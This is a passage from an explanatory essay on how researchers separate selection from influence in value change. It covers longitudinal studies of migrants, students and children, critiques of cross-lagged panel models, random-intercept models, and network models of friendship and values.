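Neither change clearly shows the migrants adopting British values. Self-direction rose as predicted, but it passed the British average and ended further from it than it had started. Bardi and colleagues suggest that newcomers may overcompensate in order to fit in, or that life in Britain gave them more chances to be independent. Power rose, although the original prediction was that it would fall. Bardi and colleagues count this as adaptation because the migrants had started below the British average. But the migrants had also started below the Polish average, so the rise brought them closer to both countries.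 They may have been returning to normal after caring unusually little about status around the time of the move.

All ten values together give better evidence of influence. The overall difference between the migrants and the British sample shrank at each survey and had roughly halved by the last. But nobody followed a group of Poles who stayed in Poland between 2007 and 2009. If people there were changing in the same way, or if people in their twenties generally change that way, the change would look like an effect of living in Britain.

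Bardi and colleagues attribute the differences between the three groups to how much of their lives changed. The recruits mostly kept their homes and friends, many students moved to a new city, and the migrants changed country, language and nearly everything else. Someone who changes only jobs can still pursue their old values at the weekend. This explanation is plausible, but the analysis also included nearly four times as many migrants as recruits, and the researchers followed the migrants for twice as long. Sample size and length of follow-up can't explain everything, since 131 psychology students showed no significant change in the predicted values over two years. Still, length of follow-up probably matters. According to *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023), researchers using short panels have concluded that lasting change in attitudes and values is rare after the early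 years, while longer panels increasingly show change after major transitions.

### Who is missing at the end

All three studies lost more than half of the people who had started.

| | First survey | In the analysis | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police recruits | 81 | 39 | 48% |
| Psychology students | 308 | 131 | 43% |
| Business students | 319 | 65 | 20% |
| Polish migrants | 418 | 151 | 36% |

Drop-out can make selection look like influence. Suppose 50 of 100 recruits value conformity highly, and 20 of the other 50 quit. Now 50 of the remaining 80 value it highly, or 63%. A researcher who compared everyone at the start with everyone at the end would see a rise from 50% to 63%, although nobody's values had changed. Among the 80 who stayed, the share was 63% at the start too. Bardi and colleagues avoided this error by comparing the same people at each point.

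Whether people leave can also depend on how the setting changed them, which is harder to detect. Suppose training makes 20 recruits value conformity more and 20 others value it less by the same amount, and the second 20 then quit. The average effect of training is zero, but among the recruits who remain, the only changes are towards conformity. The usual check, which compares the first answers of those who stayed with the first answers of those who left, would miss this because the two groups were alike until training began.

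Bardi and colleagues made the usual comparison between participants who stayed in the study and those who dropped out, and found few differences. Psychology students who stayed rated tradition higher than those who dropped out, and migrants who stayed rated hedonism lower and had more education. These results suggest that the two groups were similar at the start, but they can't show whether people dropped out because their values had changed.

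*The Temporal Reciprocity of Values and Beliefs* (Goodwin, Polek and Bardi, 2012) reports 51% retention for the migrant panel, but 40 of the 214 people who answered the third survey had returned to Poland. Both analyses of the panel excluded them. Like nurses who quit, these people had left the setting, and their answers might have shown whether they had fitted Britain less well from the start or had moved away from British values while living there.

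### Events that nobody chose

Recruits, students and migrants chose their new setting, so they may have had little need to adapt. A pandemic affects people regardless of their values, which removes this kind of selection, but because everyone lives through it, there is no obvious comparison group.

For *Basic personal values in the midst of the COVID-19 pandemic in Italy*, Vecchione (2022) surveyed 187 Italians in late July 2020, when infections were low, and again about 100 days later, at the peak of the second wave. He expected them to value conservation more and openness to change less as the danger grew. On a six-point scale, the average score for conservation went from 4.04 to 4.05, and the average for openness went from 4.27 to 4.26.

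Conservation values rose more among the 44 participants who said that their finances had become harder since before the pandemic than among the 143 who reported no change. The effect was modest, with a standardised size of 0.18. Participants recalled their pre-pandemic finances in the same November survey that measured their values for the second time, so someone who had become more anxious about security might have remembered the past as more comfortable than it was. Losing income is also not random, since it depends partly on the kind of work someone had chosen.

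Vecchione had no measurements from before the pandemic, so his participants' values could have changed in March and not changed back. He describes two panels that did have earlier measurements. In Australia, Daniel and colleagues found that conservation values had risen by April 2020 and fell slightly by the end of the year, with larger changes among people more worried about infection. In Poland, Bojanowska and colleagues found that security and several other values rose two weeks into the first lockdown and had mostly fallen back two weeks later. People's stated values can therefore respond quickly to an event they did not choose, but some of the response is temporary, and a study that starts a few months late could miss it.

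### Whether university changes moral attitudes

Graduates in Britain and the United States tend to have more liberal social views than non-graduates. Some critics of universities take this as a sign of indoctrination, but liberal teenagers may be more likely to go to university, and some families may encourage both liberal views and getting a degree.

*College and the “Culture War”* (Broćić and Miles, 2021) used an American panel survey that began with 3,370 teenagers in 2002 and 2003 and followed them for ten years. In three of the four rounds, participants said whether people should adjust their moral views as the world changes, and whether morals are relative, with no definite rights and wrongs for everybody. Broćić and Miles could therefore compare each person's answers over time. This removes the effect of any fixed characteristic, such as where someone grew up, as long as its effect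 on their answers doesn't change.

In this comparison, a bachelor's degree in the humanities, arts or social sciences raised support for adjusting moral views by about 0.31 standard deviations and lowered relativism by about as much. Estimates that also used differences between people were more precise but smaller, at 0.13 and 0.19. Students in these subjects seem to become more convinced that morality should change with the times and that some things are definitely right or wrong. Constant differences between people do not explain these changes, but a teenager who was already becoming less traditional might have been more likely to choose sociology, and would have continued changing without it.

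Broćić and Miles found a larger difference in concern for social order, which covers loyalty, authority and purity. Graduates in the same subjects scored 0.34 standard deviations lower than people who had never enrolled. The panel measured this concern only in its last round, however. The researchers adjusted for first-round characteristics, such as religiosity, but any relevant part of upbringing they missed could have produced some of the gap.

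*Does university make you more liberal?* (Scott, 2022) followed people in Britain born in one week of April 1970 and compared how values changed among those who gained a degree and those who did not. Gaining a degree reduced racial prejudice and authoritarianism (support for social order over individual liberty) and moved people to the right on economics. In a summary for LSE, Scott concludes that both selection and the effect of university contribute to graduates' distinctive values.

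Scott's results can be read as influence only if we assume that both groups would have changed in the same way if nobody had gone to university. Scott made this assumption more plausible by adjusting for parents' class and education, the mother's own authoritarianism and childhood test scores. Drop-out was again severe. Of about 18,400 people in the original cohort, only 1,520 had answered every question the analysis needed. Scott repeated the analysis with 15,874 people, estimating their missing answers from the rest of their data. This corrects for drop-out only as far as the recorded data can predict the missing answers.

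Comparing siblings controls for upbringing more directly, because they share much of it. *Demystifying the link between higher education and liberal values* (Simon, 2022) does this with British household surveys. The table shows how much graduates differed from non-graduates on scales from 1 to 5, where higher scores mean more support for gender equality, more environmental concern or more left-wing economic views.

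| Attitudes | No adjustment | Adjusted for background and earlier attitudes | Compared with siblings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender roles | +0.43 | +0.18 | +0.05 |
| Environment | +0.37 | +0.14 | −0.12 |
| Economy | −0.13 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

Simon concludes that most of the difference comes from who goes to university and what jobs graduates get, and that studying has only a small direct effect. The table supports a large role for background, but the sibling estimates are too imprecise to show how much effect is left after accounting for it. For gender roles, the 95% interval runs from about −0.08 to +0.18, so it just includes the estimate from the ordinary adjustment. Simon argues that the sibling estimates for gender roles and the environment would have been significant in a larger sample, but a larger sample might also have given different estimates.

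Simon and Scott also measured different effects. Simon adjusted for people's adult occupations, which removes any effect a degree has through the job it leads to, whereas Scott's estimate includes it. Siblings may also influence each other. If a graduate persuades a brother who stayed at home, comparing the two will understate the effect of university.

College's influence on students' politics may also have changed over time. According to *Clarifying the Diploma Divide* (2025), American students in the mid-1990s did not come to identify as more left-leaning during college, but later students increasingly have. *What drives the link between university study and attitudinal change?* (Simon, Devine and Furlong, 2025) starts from the view that a degree tends to make students more socially liberal and tests how this might happen.

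An effect on these attitudes would not show that people's basic values had changed. Bardi and colleagues argue that attitudes should change more easily than values because they are more specific and less central to how people see themselves. A student could change her mind about gender roles and still rate benevolence and tradition as she did before.

### What a review of 35 studies adds

Pop and David (2026), in *Do Values Change After Major Life Events?*, combined 35 studies that measured values before and after events such as education, emigration, war and economic crisis, or simply over time. The average change across all events and values was 0.33 standard deviations. The largest was 0.94, for conservation values after war or terrorist attacks, but it came from only three samples.

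For education, the changes were no larger overall than those in studies of passing time.

| | Education | Passing time |
|---|---|---|
| Concern for others | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Conservation | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| Self-enhancement | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Openness to change | 0.23 | 0.36 |

Much of the change that researchers observe during a degree might therefore have happened anyway, as Pop and David recognise. They also did not predict which way values would move, and their averages are positive even for opposite groups of values. This suggests that the averages measure how far values moved in either direction. If so, random fluctuation alone would produce an average above zero. Pop and David also attribute about 98% of the variation in results to differences between the studies rather than to chance, and consider this too much for the overall average to be meaningful.

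Most of the reviewed studies compared people before and after an event. *Selection or Socialization?* (Beck, 2019) shows how much a comparison group can matter, though for personality traits rather than values. In a sample of 19,627 Germans, Beck matched people who went through each of 12 life events, including marriage and retirement, with similar people who did not. After matching, nearly all the apparent effects of the events on personality disappeared.

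## Using repeated measurements to test which came first

Researchers can measure the values of recruits, students and migrants before and after a particular event, but many questions about values don't involve such an event. For example, a nurse may come to care more about her patients, and stay late with them more often, over several ordinary years on the same ward. If researchers measure both repeatedly, they can check whether a rise in one tends to come before a rise in the other.

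### The cross-lagged panel model

The usual tool is the cross-lagged panel model. In a review of 270 medical and psychological articles on how two things affect each other, it made up more than 90% of the statistical models, as Usami (2022) reports in *Statistical Models for the Inference of Within-person Relations*. Write V(t) for how highly a nurse rates caring at measurement t, and B(t) for how often she stays late. The model predicts each from both of the previous measurements:

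V(t) = a₁ + s₁·V(t−1) + c₁·B(t−1) + e₁(t)

B(t) = a₂ + s₂·B(t−1) + c₂·V(t−1) + e₂(t)

- a₁ and a₂ are constants. If they differ from one measurement to the next, they absorb changes that affect everybody.
- s₁ and s₂ are the autoregressive coefficients. They show how far people who were above average last time are still above average now.
- c₁ is a cross-lagged coefficient. Take two nurses who gave the same rating last time, one of whom stayed late one unit more often. c₁ is how much higher we expect her rating to be now. Researchers usually read it as the influence of behaviour on values.
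- c₂ is the other cross-lagged coefficient. It compares two nurses who stayed late equally often but gave different ratings, and researchers read it as the influence of values on behaviour.
- e₁ and e₂ are whatever the earlier measurements fail to predict. The model lets them correlate, since something may have affected both the rating and the behaviour in the same year.

### How it finds influence where there is none

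Suppose that half of the variation in nurses' ratings comes from a stable trait that differs between nurses, and the other half from random fluctuation that is gone by the next measurement. The same is true of staying late. Suppose also that the two stable traits correlate at 0.5, perhaps because of upbringing, and that values and behaviour do not influence each other.

Each variable then correlates with itself at 0.5 over time, because only the stable half carries over. Ratings and behaviour correlate at 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, whether researchers measure them in the same year or in different years. With all the variables in standard units, the model's estimate for the influence of values on behaviour is

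c₂ = (0.25 − 0.25 × 0.5) / (1 − 0.25²) = (0.25 − 0.125) / (1 − 0.0625) ≈ 0.13.

The estimated influence of behaviour on values is also 0.13, so a researcher would conclude that each influences the other. With 310 people, an effect of this size would be statistically significant in roughly three out of four samples.

The error has the same source as the false contagion between Ian and Joey. If two nurses stayed late equally often last year, the one who rates caring higher probably stayed late less often than she usually does, and she will tend to return to her usual level. Her rating therefore predicts an increase in staying late without causing it.

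Cao (2026), in *The Random Intercept Cross-Lagged Panel Model as a Statistical Model*, derives a general formula for the error. Put the true coefficients in a table of numbers F, the variances and covariances of the stable traits in Ω, and those of the temporary deviations in K. Then, in matrix notation with I as the identity matrix,

reported coefficients − true coefficients = (I − F) Ω (Ω + K)⁻¹.

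Without stable traits, Ω and the error are both zero. Stable traits can make the model miss a real effect or give it the wrong sign. If a temporary rise in a nurse's rating reduced how much she later stayed late, with a coefficient of −0.1, the model in this example would estimate +0.08. If the true coefficient were −0.25, the estimate would be zero.

Attributing half of the variation to stable traits is not extreme. Usami estimated that among Tokyo teenagers, stable traits account for 25% of the variation in depressive symptoms, 55% in sleep duration and 75% in body mass index. *The Cross-Lagged Panel Model Almost Always Provides Evidence for Causal Effects* used real data from a large panel to test random pairs of variables with correlations between 0.20 and 0.70, and found significant "causal" effects in 98% of the pairs. Some of these variables may influence each other. But the median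 effect was larger than the median in published research, so an effect of ordinary size from a cross-lagged panel model is hardly evidence of influence.

### Removing each person's usual level

In 2015 Hamaker, Kuiper and Grasman proposed the random-intercept cross-lagged panel model, which first separates each person's usual level from the deviations around it:

V(t) = m₁(t) + T₁ + v(t)

B(t) = m₂(t) + T₂ + b(t)

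Here m₁ and m₂ are the averages for the whole group at each measurement. T₁ and T₂ are the person's stable traits, which stay fixed throughout the study and may correlate with each other. What remains, v and b, is how far the person is from her own usual level at the time. The model then applies the earlier equations to these deviations only:

v(t) = s₁·v(t−1) + c₁·b(t−1) + e₁(t)

b(t) = s₂·b(t−1) + c₂·v(t−1) + e₂(t)

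The coefficient c₂ now shows whether a nurse who rated caring higher than she usually does goes on to stay late more than she usually does. In the invented example she doesn't, so with enough data the model would give a cross-effect of zero.

The newer model needs at least three measurements. Suppose that a rating correlates with itself at 0.6 after one year and 0.52 after two. The correlation falls from 1 by 0.4 in the first year and by another 0.08 in the second. The second fall is a fifth of the first, so a fifth of each deviation carries over from year to year, and the correlation will level off at 0.5, the share due to the stable trait. With only two measurements, we would see the first fall but could not tell where the correlation would level off. Usami notes that 39% of the 270 reviewed articles had only two measurements, so the newer model could not be used for them.

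The choice of model can change the conclusion. Usami fitted both models to data from 4,671 American adolescents who had answered questions six times about smoking in films and their own smoking. The estimated cross-effects differed between the models in size, statistical significance and even sign, and the newer model fitted the data better.

### What the newer model still misses

The newer model has the same limitation as Broćić and Miles's comparison of each person's answers over time. It removes common causes whose effects stay constant, but not causes that vary over time.

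Suppose nurses have no stable traits, and morale on each nurse's ward accounts for half the variation in both her rating and her staying late. Morale changes slowly, with a correlation of 0.8 from one year to the next. Again, neither values nor behaviour influences the other. The older model would give a cross-effect of 0.27 in each direction. The random-intercept model, with constant coefficients and three measurements, would fit the correlations perfectly and still give 0.11. It would also attribute about 30% of the variation to stable traits that do not exist. *A note on the occurrence of the illusory between-person component* (Robitzsch and Lüdtke, 2024) discusses a simulation by Bailey and colleagues in which omitted causes that change over time produced such imaginary traits.

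*Spurious effects in random-intercept cross-lagged panel models* (Sorjonen, Nilsonne and colleagues, 2026) reports 960 simulations of 10,000 virtual people each. In each simulation, two variables had no effect on each other, but a shared factor that changed over time could affect both. The random-intercept model estimated positive effects between the variables whenever the factor affected both and persisted between measurements. The error grew as the factor became more persistent.

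They also reanalysed data on 1,856 Dutch teenagers in which low self-esteem had seemed to lead to problematic eating. The random-intercept model gave an effect of −0.12 on later emotional eating, but a simpler analysis of each person's deviations from their own average gave 0.00. The simulations are better evidence than this comparison, because with only three measurements the simpler analysis is distorted too, since each person's deviations must sum to zero.

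Measurements taken too far apart can also miss an effect. Suppose that a nurse's rating returns halfway to its usual level each month, and that her behaviour depends on last month's rating. After a year, only about 1/4,000 of any deviation remains. An annual panel would therefore find no delayed effect, even though her values were affecting her behaviour all along.

Such a fast effect would appear as a link within each wave, or round of measurement, where its direction is hard to establish. Muthén and Asparouhov (2024), in *Can Cross-Lagged Panel Modeling Be Relied on to Establish Cross-Lagged Effects?*, set out six models that fit three waves of data equally well. One is the usual model, with delayed effects in both directions. In another, values and behaviour affect each other immediately but not after a delay. Two more combine delayed effects with an immediate effect in one direction,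 and differ only in the direction of the immediate effect. The same problem arises with random intercepts. So even if the usual model finds a delayed effect, the real effect may have been immediate. Because this is again a problem of identification, a larger sample would not solve it.

Finally, neither model allows for influences that affect a single measurement and then vanish, such as a bad mood or a misread question. The invented example contained only this kind of fluctuation, but real data usually mix it with deviations that carry over. *Typical Patterns of Stability in Longitudinal Data* compares simulations to data on more than 400 variables from a 22-year Australian panel, and concludes that models without a component for such influences are likely to be badly biased. A model with such a component needs at least four waves and, according to Usami, perhaps ten to give steady estimates.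 Only 9% of the reviewed articles had six or more waves.

### The dispute over which model to use

In *Why the Cross-Lagged Panel Model Is Almost Never the Right Choice*, Lucas (2023) argues that researchers should generally stop using this older model to look for causes. In simulations under assumptions he considers realistic, the model was very likely to show effects that did not exist, and it sometimes underestimated real ones.

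A reply, *Against the ubiquity of the random intercept cross-lagged panel model*, rejects the idea that random intercepts are always better or necessary. Researchers can deal with common causes by recording and adjusting for them, or by using a model that removes any stable ones without recording them. The reply defends the first approach as reasonable in many studies.

This is right in principle. If upbringing explains the whole correlation between the nurses' stable traits, and the researchers have recorded it accurately, they can add it to the older model and the false effect of 0.13 disappears. The random-intercept model would also remove the false effect, without data on upbringing, but only if its assumptions hold, as the ward morale example showed. Critics of random intercepts do not dispute the older model's weakness. Simulations in *A comparison of different approaches for estimating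 cross-lagged effects* (2022) confirm that the older model gives biased estimates when a common cause is unmeasured.

Hamaker (2023), in *The Within-Between Dispute in Cross-Lagged Panel Research and How to Move Forward*, reports that advocates of the older model also defend it by pointing to theories about longer-lasting differences between people. Someone who wants to know why some nurses are consistently more devoted than others may not care much whether a nurse has a good year by her own standards. The random-intercept model sets aside the differences this person wants to explain. But the older model mixes them with temporary deviations, and explains them only if no important common cause is missing. Rohrer and Murayama (2023) recommend that researchers first define the effect they want to know about, then choose the design and analysis to suit it.

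The newer model's estimates are also less precise. *Are Cross-Lagged Effect Estimates Larger in the Traditional Cross-Lagged Panel Model* compares the two models in 5 studies of self-esteem and depression and 14 studies of school achievement and pupils' views of their own ability. In both sets, the random-intercept model gave smaller effects with larger standard errors. A result may therefore lose significance under the newer model because there is too little data, even if the influence is real.

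For values, Lucas has the stronger case in practice, because people differ in lasting ways in both their values and their conduct, and the older model goes wrong when they do. Its cross-effects are weak evidence of influence unless researchers have adjusted for whatever might link those lasting differences.

### Children's values and behaviour

*Reciprocal relations across time between basic values and value-expressive behaviors* (Vecchione, Döring and colleagues, 2015), the first longitudinal study of children's values and behaviour, used the older model. In December, March and June of one school year, 310 Italian pupils aged about 11 answered questionnaires. They rated 40 portraits of the kind Schwartz developed and reported how often they had recently done 16 things when they had the chance, such as lending their belongings to friends, obeying rules or trying to win competitions.

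The table shows the cross-effects between each group of values and the matching behaviour. Those of 0.14 or more were statistically significant.

| | Values on behaviour, Dec–Mar | Values on behaviour, Mar–Jun | Behaviour on values, Dec–Mar | Behaviour on values, Mar–Jun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concern for others | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Self-enhancement | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Conservation | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
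| Openness to change | 0.15 | −0.01 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

Vecchione and colleagues conclude that values and behaviour influence each other, and that values affect behaviour more (an average effect of 0.18) than behaviour affects values (an average of 0.13).

The study's correlations suggest that correlated stable traits may be the explanation instead. Self-enhancement values in December correlated with self-enhancement behaviour at 0.43 in December, 0.42 in March and 0.41 in June. The older model implies that the correlation should fade as the time between measurements grows, whereas correlated stable traits would keep it level, as in the invented example. The correlations for the other three groups of values don't clearly decline either.

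Stable traits could even explain why values seemed to have the stronger effect. The average correlation from one wave to the next was 0.63 for values and 0.48 for behaviour, and values correlated with matching behaviour at 0.37 on average. Suppose that neither influences the other and that the 0.37 correlation is as strong between waves as within one. The formula from the invented example then gives 0.22 for values on behaviour and 0.16 for behaviour on values. The two differ only because behaviour is less consistent from one wave to the next, which leaves more of it for values to predict. This calculation is rough because the published model also included opposing values and behaviours, but it shows that the results could have come about without any influence.

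A habit of rating everything highly is one plausible stable trait, because the same children reported both their values and their behaviour, and this part of the analysis used raw scores. Vecchione and colleagues argue that using self-reports for both is unlikely to create links between measurements three months apart, but a habit that lasts all year could create them.

Scholz-Kuhn and colleagues avoided that problem by having teachers rate behaviour. They followed 1,342 Swiss pupils, who were nearly 7 on average at the start, through four rounds of measurement, three to four months apart. The pupils sorted pictures of actions by importance, which prevented them from rating everything highly.

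Their model, which differed from the two described so far, gave each child their own starting level and, where the data supported it, their own trend over time. They then tested whether, after accounting for these levels and trends, values at one wave predicted behaviour at the next, and whether behaviour at one wave predicted values at the next.

| Values and matching behaviour | Values on later behaviour | Behaviour on later values |
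|---|---|---|
| Self-enhancement and achievement-oriented behaviour | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Concern for others and supportive behaviour | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Openness to change and learning-oriented behaviour | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Conservation and disciplined behaviour | 0.05 (not significant) | 0.05 |

These numbers are in points on the rating scales, so they are not comparable with the Italian ones. A child who scored one point higher on self-enhancement later received an achievement-oriented rating 0.08 points higher. This difference is less than a tenth of a standard deviation.

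Scholz-Kuhn and colleagues had expected that behaviour might predict values better than values predict behaviour in children this young. Behaviour significantly predicted later values in all four pairs, while values significantly predicted later behaviour in every pair except conservation. But the two effects for conservation are the same size and differ only in how precisely they were estimated, so the results give little reason to think that one direction is stronger.

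The model also compared each child's values and behaviour with those of classmates, not with the child's own usual level. A child who always values achievement and competes more than her classmates could contribute to these effects without either one changing the other. The Swiss links are more convincing than the Italian ones because the Swiss study used separate reporters, but neither study isolates change within a child.

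### Values, well-being and attitudes

Two studies of values did use the random-intercept model, though neither covered concrete behaviour. *The longitudinal interplay between personal values and subjective well-being* (Grosz, Schwartz and Lechner, 2021) analysed 12 waves of a German panel with 9,723 participants. It was a registered report, so reviewers approved the hypotheses and planned analysis before seeing any results. Grosz et al. predicted that valuing openness to change raises well-being, and that higher well-being in turn leads people to value openness more.

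They tested both directions for two kinds of well-being, how people judge their lives and how they feel. All four effects were significant over six months, but only one was significant over 18 months. Neither direction appeared to dominate. There was little sign that the other three groups of values influenced well-being or that well-being influenced them.

Because the model compared people with their own usual level, a generally cheerful and adventurous temperament cannot explain the six-month effects, but a temporary common cause still could. For example, someone recovering from an illness might gradually feel better and become keener on new experiences, without either change causing the other. Grosz and colleagues say they could not rule out such causes. The weaker results over 18 months suggest that any influence fades, or that its size depends heavily on the gap between measurements.

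*Longitudinal analysis of the relation between changes in human values* (2025) followed 1,044 people from 2008 to 2020 and related their values to their attitudes towards marriage, income equality, foreigners and euthanasia. It found effects in both directions, which were small because values and attitudes were both fairly stable. Values seemed to influence attitudes more than the reverse, and most of the effects concerned marriage and income equality.

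That difference in strength needs to be interpreted cautiously, for the same reason as in the Italian study. When people report a variable less consistently, there is more variation for other variables to predict, even after the analysis has removed stable levels.

| Study | Participants | Waves and length | Model | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vecchione and colleagues | 310 Italian pupils | 3 over 6 months | Cross-lagged | Effects both ways, average 0.18 and 0.13 |
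| Scholz-Kuhn and colleagues | 1,342 Swiss pupils | 4, three to four months apart | Growth curves with earlier predictors | Effects both ways, 0.04 to 0.09 scale points |
| Grosz and colleagues | 9,723 people in Germany | 12 waves | Random-intercept | Openness and well-being linked both ways, mostly over six months |
| *Longitudinal analysis of the relation between changes in human values* | 1,044 people aged 16 to 84 at the start | 12 years | Random-intercept | Small effects both ways |

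The evidence that best rules out stable common causes is therefore about how people feel and what they think. These panels show that values and behaviour predict each other, but they do not show how much of that prediction is due to influence.

### Whether adults change lastingly

The random-intercept model treats each person's usual level as fixed for the whole study. Sociologists have tested how well that describes adults. Under one theory, people's dispositions settle by adulthood, and their later answers fluctuate around a fixed point. Under the other, people keep updating their views, and each change lasts until something else alters it.

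Repeated measurements can help show whether people's answers fluctuate around a settled level or people update their views. If the level is settled, an answer from four years ago should predict today's answer about as well as one from two years ago. If people update, the more recent answer should predict better.

Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues, in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, summarise two earlier studies that seemed to disagree. The first, Kiley and Vaisey (2020), used three waves of an American survey over four years. For 39% of the questions, the data favoured a model with no lasting change. For the rest, the lasting changes were mostly small, and they were more common among people aged 18 to 30 and on questions about topics such as gay marriage and attending religious services.

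Lersch's *Change in personal culture over the life course* used panels of up to 36 years and allowed each person's answers to change steadily over time. The data favoured such trends for 297 of 428 questions and settled dispositions for 112. But people's answers moved by only about 0.07 standard deviations in ten years on average. Both studies found that lasting change is common and usually small, and they disagreed mainly about whether to emphasise how common it is or how small.

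Edelmann and colleagues measured how much people change instead of whether they change. They divided the variation in answers into stable differences between people, steady change within people, and fluctuation. They then left out the fluctuation and calculated what share of the remaining variation came from steady change. If stable differences accounted for eight units of variation and steady change for one, the share would be one ninth. Across 609 questions from seven panels in five countries, the share was generally small, with some clear exceptions.

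These questions cover attitudes, beliefs and practices as well as values, so the result may not hold equally for each of Schwartz's ten values. It suggests that treating people's levels as fixed is a reasonable approximation over a few years, but less safe over 12. It also affects how to interpret an effect from the random-intercept model. If a happier summer makes someone value novelty more in the winter, but she is back at her usual level a year later, the summer influenced her but explains very little of why she values novelty more than her neighbour does.

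Most of that difference already existed when the panels began, but selection did not necessarily produce it. The stable part reflects everything that happened to people before their first interview, including years in a job or a marriage that may have changed them. A panel that starts with 40-year-old nurses cannot show whether working on a ward shaped their values at 25.

Edelmann and colleagues also found less lasting change among American college graduates than among people without a degree. They suggest that college makes people's views more settled. People whose views were already settled may instead have been more likely to finish college, and researchers cannot tell which explanation is right from a panel that begins after graduation.

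## Separating choice of company from the effect of company

Most panels treat each person as a separate case, although the values of a person's friends may be changing at the same time as their own. Friends tend to have similar values, which may be because people choose friends like themselves (homophily), because friends influence each other, or both.

An obvious approach is to put friends into a cross-lagged model. If a nurse's rating of caring predicts her friends' later average, that would suggest selection, and if their average predicts her later rating, that would suggest influence. Steglich, Snijders and Pearson, in *Dynamic Networks and Behavior*, give three reasons to distrust the result:

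- Each person is a case in the analysis and also a friend in other people's cases, so the cases aren't independent.
- People become friends for reasons unrelated to the value. For example, two people with a friend in common often become friends. If both already resemble that friend, they will resemble each other too.
- Changes between waves can go unseen. Two pupils might be non-drinking strangers at one wave and non-drinking friends at the next, which looks like selection. But one of them may have started drinking because he was lonely, and stopped once the other befriended him.

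Their solution is the stochastic actor-oriented model, which simulates how friendships and values change together.

### How the model works

The researcher needs a group with a clear boundary, such as one year group in a school, and at least two waves of data. In each wave, everyone names their friends and rates the value. The data have to cover the whole group because selection depends on whom people passed over as well as whom they chose.

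In the model, the changes between waves happen in many small steps, at random moments. At each step, one person gets a chance either to add or drop one friendship or to move their own value up or down by one point. They can also change nothing. One rate sets how often people get a chance to change a friendship, and another sets how often they get a chance to change their value. If the rates are 6 and 1.5, four out of five chances concern friendships.

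Two functions determine what people are likely to do with these chances. The first scores the friends a person could have. With invented weights, it might be

score of ties = −2 × (people she names) + 2 × (those who also name her) + 1 × (total similarity to the people she names).

The similarity of two people is 1 minus the gap between their ratings, divided by the largest possible gap. The second function scores the values a person could hold:

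score of a value = 4 × (average similarity to her friends).

The weight of 1 on similarity in the first function measures selection, and the weight of 4 in the second measures influence. The probability of each option is exp(its score) divided by the sum of exp(score) over all options.

In a simple example, two nurses, Ana and Bea, rate caring from 1 to 5. Ana's rating is 5 and Bea's is 4. Bea already names Ana as a friend, and so does Cal, whose rating is 1. Ana hasn't named any friends yet, and now gets a chance to name one, either Bea or Cal.

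| Ana's options | Score | Probability | Probability if the selection weight were 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name Bea | −2 + 2 + 0.75 = 0.75 | 51% | 33% |
| Name Cal | −2 + 2 + 0 = 0 | 24% | 33% |
| Name nobody | 0 | 24% | 33% |

Ana names Bea. Next, Bea gets a chance to change her rating, and Ana is the only friend she names.

| Bea's options | Score | Probability | Probability if the influence weight were 0 |
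|---|---|---|---|
| Move down to 3 | 4 × 0.5 = 2 | 9% | 33% |
| Stay at 4 | 4 × 0.75 = 3 | 24% | 33% |
| Move up to 5 | 4 × 1 = 4 | 67% | 33% |

If Bea moves up, the two friends will have the same rating at the next wave, partly through selection and partly through influence. Real applications include more terms, such as a tendency to befriend friends of friends or a general drift towards certain ratings. The scores don't have to describe what people consciously want, and the model assumes that nobody plans ahead for how others will react.

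### Estimating both weights together

Nobody observes the steps themselves, so researchers have to infer the weights from the waves. Selection and influence leave different traces. Under selection, people who were already similar at one wave are more likely to be friends at the next. Under influence, people who were already friends at one wave are more similar at the next. Steglich and colleagues therefore calculate two quantities from the real data:

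- for selection, the total similarity at the earlier wave between people who are friends at the later wave
- for influence, each person's average similarity at the later wave to those who were their friends at the earlier wave, added up over everyone.

A computer then starts from the real first wave, tries a set of weights and repeatedly simulates the steps up to the next wave. If the simulations produce too few friendships between people who were already similar, it raises the selection weight. If friends end up too different from each other, it raises the influence weight. It adjusts all the weights together until the simulated averages match the real data, so the estimates of selection and influence each account for the other.

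Steglich and colleagues applied the model to smoking and drinking among 160 pupils in one year group at a Glasgow school. The pupils were 12 or 13 at the first of three annual surveys and could name up to six friends.

| | Selection weight (standard error) | Influence weight (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | 0.73 (0.39) | 6.70 (2.18) |
| Smoking | 0.27 (0.16) | 2.63 (1.06) |

Both influence weights were statistically significant, but the selection weights fell just short. Both selection weights were significant in a cruder model that left out friends of friends and most other reasons for friendship. Some of the apparent preference for fellow drinkers or smokers was therefore probably due to those other reasons.

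The selection and influence weights are on different scales, so their sizes don't show which process matters more. To compare the processes, the researchers switched each one off in simulations and measured how much less similar friends became. Influence contributed more for alcohol, but the result for smoking depended on how they measured similarity. Influence accounted for about 38% of the similarity the model produced and selection for 25% by one standard measure, but the figures were about 21% and 35% by another. So separating the two processes in a model may not settle which is larger.

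### What the result depends on

The most important assumption is that no unmeasured trait drives both friendships and values. Suppose nobody recorded the nurses' religion. In the autumn, nurses befriend others from their own church, and in the spring a campaign at one church makes its members care more about strangers. Friends become more alike after becoming friends, so the model would attribute the similarity to influence. If the campaign came before the friendships, the model would attribute the same similarity to selection. Steglich and colleagues acknowledge that no study without an experiment can rule this out, and Shalizi and Thomas proved that the problem is general. The model as they present it also has no equivalent of random intercepts, so it doesn't adjust even for stable traits unless researchers have measured them.

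Other assumptions matter too:

- What people do next depends only on the current friendships, values and recorded characteristics. A friendship of ten years counts the same as one of ten days unless the researcher adds its length.
- People change one thing at a time, so two people can't agree to become friends on condition that one of them changes.
- The answers contain no errors. This is a demanding assumption for values, since people's ratings fluctuate from one survey to the next.
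- The group includes most of the company that matters. A pupil's friends from other schools or from online games are missing from the data.

### Friends and values among adolescents

*Values in adolescent friendship networks* (Kindschi, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2019) applied the model to Schwartz's values in 73 networks of adolescents, using Swiss and Polish questionnaires. In three waves, pupils rated their values and said how much spare time they spent with each classmate. The researchers estimated separate weights for starting a friendship and for keeping one. An asterisk marks estimates significant at the 5% level.

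| | Concern for others | Conservation | Self-enhancement | Openness to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection: similar values, starting a friendship | 0.13 | −0.60 | −0.13 | 0.19 |
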